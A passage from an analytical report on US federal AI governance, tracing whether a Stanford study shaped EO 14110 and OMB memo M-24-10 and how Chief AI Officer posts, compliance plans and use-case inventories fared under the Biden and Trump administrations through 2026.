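Some of these matches are weak evidence of influence, because an order followed by an OMB memo is the usual way to give agencies new duties, and almost anyone writing about leadership would ask for senior people. The combination of promotion and oversight in one job is stronger evidence, because the administration could easily have split them. The option of giving the work to an existing chief information officer, which the committee suggested and M-24-10 allowed, is also stronger evidence.

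Even if the administration did follow the committee, it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the study. The personal links between the two go beyond Ho's membership. The committee's acknowledgements thank Lawrence and Cui among the people "whose support made this Committee's work and report possible". In their 2023 paper, Lawrence and colleagues thank Victoria Espinel, Janet Haven and Fred Oswald, who were also committee members, for comments. These links made the study very likely to reach the committee, but they also mean that the committee's citations of it aren't independent endorsements. However, NAIAC presented its report as the consensus of all 26 members, most of whom had no obvious stake in the Stanford work.

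The committee also had other reasons to worry about leadership. It noted that the National AI Initiative Office had been without a director since August 2022 and had been run for most of its existence by three full-time staff on loan. It also cited work from the World Economic Forum and Berkeley on the value of senior support. The committee had been meeting since May 2022, so members may have favoured a senior AI official before they saw the Stanford figures. I think the footnotes show that the committee used the study as evidence for the proposal, but they don't show that the idea came from the study.

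The administration could also have influenced the committee. White House officials briefed the committee's working groups during its first year, and the committee may have recommended some things because it knew the administration was already considering them.

### Older sources of the same ideas

Several parts of the new rules have precedents older than the Stanford report. The Department of Health and Human Services named a chief AI officer in 2021, and the Department of Defense announced a combined chief digital and AI officer at the end of that year, so the White House had existing examples to copy. NAIAC also assumed that some agencies already had such posts, since it proposed Chief AI Officers only for agencies "where one does not yet exist".

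The call for stronger White House coordination also predates the report. The committee traced it to earlier sources, including the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which had proposed a new body in the President's office to coordinate technology policy. Lawrence had worked at the commission, so she and her co-authors may partly have been passing on an existing idea.

The requirement for compliance plans came from the AI in Government Act. According to GAO, the Act required OMB to issue a memo that covered the responsibilities of the officials in charge of AI and included a template for the plans. OMB also had to update the memo every two years for a decade, which explains why M-24-10 requires plans until 2036. GAO gives the original deadline as 23 September 2021, slightly earlier than the October date in the 2023 paper. When GAO asked about the missing memo, OMB replied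 that its November 2023 draft, which became M-24-10, would meet the requirement.

So OMB had to issue a memo of this kind regardless of the Stanford report. The report might still have affected the timing by showing publicly that the memo was more than a year late. In May 2023, NAIAC said it understood that OMB had "taken steps" on its overdue duties, and the White House announced that month that a draft would appear in the summer. But ChatGPT had come out three weeks before the Stanford report, and by spring the whole government was under pressure to do something about AI, which would have made a late memo awkward even if the report had never been published.

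The inventories also predate the report, so it can't be the reason they exist. It could have influenced the details, because OMB's 2024 instructions fixed several ambiguities that Lawrence and her co-authors had documented, such as what a missing inventory meant. But OMB could also have learned what needed fixing from the agencies, which had run into some of the same problems. Officials told GAO that they had interpreted the old instructions differently, and Veterans Affairs complained that the choices on the inventory form didn't fit its systems.

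### What the authors say about the order

In their February 2024 article for Stanford HAI, Lawrence, Ho and their colleagues write that the administration "seems to have taken these lessons to heart". They point to the order's clearer tasks, named responsibilities, deadlines and reporting requirements, and say that public accountability appears to have spurred efforts to fill the leadership vacuum. These are hedged inferences from the order's contents. The article doesn't quote an official who used the study or identify a document that credits it.

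Presidents normally cite their legal authority in executive orders, not research, so a citation in the order would have been unusual. Drafts, meeting records or the recollections of the people who wrote the rules would be better evidence.

OSTP, the White House science office, disagreed with a recommendation for clearer mandates that was very close to what Lawrence and her co-authors had asked for. In its review, GAO had recommended that OSTP tell agencies which of them had to write plans for regulating AI. In November 2023, ten days after President Biden signed EO 14110, OSTP's lawyer told the auditors that the 2019 order didn't require the office to tell agencies they had been designated.

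## Did the new rules work, and which of them remain?

Agencies followed the new rules much more fully than the earlier ones, at least on paper. By October 2024, nearly every large agency had publicly named a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) and published a compliance plan. But most of these officers already had another main job, and few agencies asked for much money to support them. President Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025, but his administration kept the officers, the plans and the inventories. The inventories have grown quickly since then, but in 2025 most entries for the riskiest systems in use lacked some of the safety information that OMB requires.

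### The first year

In late January 2024, 90 days after President Biden signed the order, the White House announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then. In the Stanford HAI review, Lawrence and her co-authors confirmed that 11 were fully implemented and eight were in progress, but they couldn't verify the other two. For example, they found no separate record of an AI working group that the Department of Transportation had reportedly set up. Some duties had no natural end, so "in progress" didn't always mean that an agency had fallen short. Even counting only the 11, the implementation rate was 52 percent, about twice what the researchers had been able to confirm in 2022 for the earlier laws.

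GAO had better access, since its auditors could read internal documents and interview officials. In September 2024 it reported that the government had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined. But the auditors had chosen requirements on management and hiring that were due by the end of March, affected the whole government and had a clear end product, which probably made them among the easiest to finish. Two of them only required a body to "consider" something. GAO also counted at least one requirement that was met late. The General Services Administration issued its final framework for deciding which new technologies to clear first for government cloud systems on 27 June, about three months after the latest deadline in the sample.

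All 13 requirements applied to a few central bodies, such as OMB and the Office of Personnel Management. The result is good evidence of the White House leadership that Lawrence and her co-authors had called for, but it provides little evidence about the hundreds of agencies that had to carry out OMB's memo.

### Leadership in name and in practice

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) looked at those agencies in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, the study that the Administrative Conference commissioned from Stanford. Its six authors included Ho but not Lawrence, whom they thank for comments.

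The researchers searched for public evidence from 266 agencies and bureaus up to 20 October 2024, using agency websites, AI.gov and search engines. They scored the compliance plans on 18 points, read agencies' budget requests for fiscal year 2025 and held anonymous interviews with a group of CAIOs. They reported separate results for 35 large agencies: the 24 CFO Act agencies and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees.

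| By October 2024 | All agencies and bureaus | Large agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly named a CAIO | 80 of 266 (30%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| Published a compliance plan or a statement that they had no covered AI | 55 of 266 (21%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |

The figures for all agencies probably understate compliance. Some agencies may have given OMB a name without publishing it, and many of the 266 are bureaus inside larger departments. M-24-10 didn't make clear whether a bureau needed its own CAIO or could rely on its department's. Counting only the parent bodies raises the share that had named one from 30 to 76 percent. Two years before this count, Lawrence and her co-authors had asked for mandates that specify which sub-agencies must comply.

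Wang and colleagues contrast the 86 percent of large agencies that filed a plan or statement with the 12 percent of agencies that had published AI plans under EO 13859. The two percentages cover different groups of agencies and different documents. The 12 percent is five of 40 agencies, many of them independent regulators, and their plans were about regulating AI in industry. The agencies behind the 86 percent were selected for their size, so they have more staff to write plans, and their plans were about their own use of AI.

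A stricter comparison still shows a large improvement. Of 86 parent bodies of every size, 55 (64 percent) had filed something by October 2024. The most favourable figure for the earlier plans is five of 22 (23 percent), which excludes the independent regulators. The agencies in the later count also had less time, since Wang and colleagues checked less than four weeks after the deadline, while the 2022 researchers checked almost 18 months after the earlier one.

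The evidence on what the new officials could do is less encouraging. Of the 80 named CAIOs, 71 (89 percent) held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Only the Department of Justice had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Just over half of the 80 had identifiable technology experience outside government, but few of those had worked specifically on AI. One interviewee thought members of the council where CAIOs meet knew too little about AI.

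It can make sense for a CAIO to hold a second post. Some CAIOs said a small agency didn't have enough AI work for a full-time job, and an insider already knows the agency's systems and the people who run them. But CAIOs at larger agencies saw benefits in a dedicated post, because answering Congress, auditors and the press could take up much of their time for AI.

Few agencies requested money for the role. Wang and colleagues report that 65 percent of the 266 agencies made no specific request for AI funding. The true share may be higher, since only 60 agencies (23 percent) gave AI its own line in the budget. The Department of Defense asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. The other agencies that requested money for a CAIO's office asked for $270,000 on average, which might pay for one or two people. Timing explains some of this. Federal budgeting starts about a year and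 a half before the fiscal year, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a review by the Washington think tank Brookings. Agencies therefore began work on these requests before EO 14110 existed.

The compliance plans are mixed evidence on whether CAIOs could get answers from every office, the problem at the Department of Energy in 2022. Of the 42 agencies that published a full plan, 31 described a way of collecting AI uses from all their sub-agencies. Thirty-seven mentioned a governance board, but only 14 explained how the board would achieve what they expected of it. Twenty-eight reported barriers to using AI responsibly, and the Department of Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

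Based on their interviews, Wang and colleagues worried that short deadlines and a focus on risk rules could encourage "compliance theater", much as Lawrence and her co-authors had warned against box-ticking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured formal compliance and couldn't tell whether it made agencies better at using AI.

### What the Trump administration changed

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also cancelled many other Biden policies. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out, this didn't undo what agencies had already done under EO 14110. M-24-10 therefore remained in place. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise the memo to fit a policy of American dominance in AI, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating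 Federal Use of AI* (2025).

OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. The administration presented it as a cut in red tape. In the White House's *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025), the official Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. But Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, kept most of the machinery that agencies had just built:

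| Feature | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CAIO | Every agency; 21 duties | Every agency; 10 broader duties |
| Lowest grade for a CAIO outside the CFO Act agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Governance board in CFO Act agencies | At least two meetings a year | No minimum number of meetings |
| Compliance plan | Every two years until 2036 | Every two years until 2036 |
| AI use case inventory | Every year | Every year |
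| AI strategy | CFO Act agencies | CFO Act agencies |
| Riskiest AI | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Small pilot projects | No separate exemption | Exempt from the safeguards if the CAIO certifies them |

The central test is still whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a serious decision, and the main safeguards remain, so merging the two risk categories matters less than it might seem.

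The protections for individuals did change. Langevin (2026) compares the memos in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, and finds that M-25-21 drops the duty to notify the public in plain language, the right to opt out of some AI decisions, and specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination. People can still appeal or ask for a human review "when appropriate". Both memos allow waivers on the same two grounds, so I don't think the text supports Langevin's description of the new waivers as more permissive.

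A less obvious change weakens the CAIO. Under M-24-10, the CAIO decided whether a system on OMB's list of presumed risks didn't belong there. Under M-25-21, another suitable official can decide this and notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can overrule the decision, but has to notice the problem first. Vought also wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risks of AI, to speed up decisions. Bureaus therefore have more room to classify their own systems, and the CAIO has less leverage from controlling waivers than before.

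### The inventories and the officers in 2026

The AI use case inventories have improved most clearly in coverage. According to Brookings, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025. That was 69 percent more than in 2024 and about five times the 710 listed in 2023, when only 21 agencies took part. Some of the growth reflects clearer instructions as well as greater use of AI. The entries are also inconsistent, since only some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses. Thirteen large agencies supplied 76 percent of the total.

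Agencies labelled 445 uses as risky, up from 351, but the share of all entries with that label fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries between the two years and found that agencies had kept the risk label on 85 percent of those that had carried one. They removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, such as tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 removals by saying that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision.

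Two bureaus in the Department of Homeland Security apply the definition of high-impact AI differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that AI wasn't high-impact when its output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled uses high-impact even when it noted that the output wasn't the only basis. The same kind of tool can therefore need the full safeguards in one bureau but not in the other.

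More than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about how agencies were managing the risks. This is the most serious gap in the current system, because disclosure matters most for these uses. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards. Some agencies had marked the work as "in-progress" for systems that were already running.

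A change of leadership can also disrupt an inventory. The Small Business Administration gave GAO auditors an internal list of 21 AI uses from 2024, according to FedScoop. Officials said that by March 2025 the agency had paused or ended every use on the list that it had deployed, to allow time to check them against the new executive orders and the priorities of a new CAIO and a new chief information officer. OMB's guidance requires agencies to report pilots and uses discontinued within the past year, so pausing a project doesn't remove the duty to disclose it.

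It has become harder to find out who the CAIOs are. In February 2024, Stanford HAI complained that AI.gov no longer served as a record of agencies' work on AI. By that autumn, the site listed CAIOs and compliance plans, but only for 69 agencies. Brookings found in April 2026 that the list was gone. Agencies still have their own duties to publish, but anyone repeating the 2024 count would have to visit hundreds of websites.

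Some agencies still have more substantial CAIO posts than others. Langevin reports that some CAIOs are career officials with their own expert staff, while others hold the job in an acting capacity or combine it with unrelated work. According to the 2025 compliance plans, Homeland Security had a defined process for granting waivers, but the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still writing one. Langevin cites the 2023 paper's figures as evidence that agencies struggled to carry out AI policy before the current administration gave them more discretion.

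Federal AI hiring has fallen. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. It found only 160 for full-time posts between the start of 2025 and its review in April 2026. Staff cuts in early 2025 may have removed some of the specialists hired under President Biden, because recent recruits on probation are the easiest to dismiss. The administration has since created the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for two years. The program may help with individual projects, but it won't build the permanent expertise that Lawrence and her co-authors wanted Congress to fund.

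The Department of Defense's experience suggests that a large budget isn't enough either. The department had requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, but in October 2026 GAO found that the officer had staffing and collaboration problems in overseeing the responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for this oversight had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February. By then, the department had counted 378 uses of AI.

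The most recent change mainly affects vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order doesn't abolish CAIOs or inventories. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order defines the new term using an existing statute's definition of AI. Giella also found agencies using both terms on the same web pages. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also concludes that legal definitions stay the same for now.

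The order takes its definition from section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, while M-25-21 and the inventories use a different one from a 2018 defence act. An agency that simply renamed its list a "Super Intelligence" inventory could create doubt about which definition applied. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That draft couldn't narrow the statutory duties unless Congress adopted it.

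### Why so much survived

President Trump couldn't have removed some of these rules without Congress. Vought cites the AI in Government Act as the basis for the compliance plans and the Advancing American AI Act as the basis for the inventories. The survival of these two requirements shows mainly that Congress hadn't repealed the statutes.

The CAIOs are more informative because Vought cites only executive orders as the basis for them. One of those orders, EO 13960 from President Trump's first term, let agencies put somebody junior in charge. His second administration could have returned to that rule, but it kept the CAIO title from President Biden's rules, along with the requirement for a top-tier official in the largest agencies and regular access to the deputy secretary. Just before the change of president, FedScoop noted that CAIOs weren't controversial and that members of both parties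 had proposed writing them into law.

This support makes the posts likely to last, although a later OMB director could abolish them with another memo. M-25-21 ends the council of CAIOs in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

Support from both parties also makes the idea harder to trace to a single report. By 2025, Vought and his staff could draw on President Trump's own 2020 order and almost a year of experience with CAIOs across the government, so they did not need a Stanford study to see the case for keeping CAIOs.
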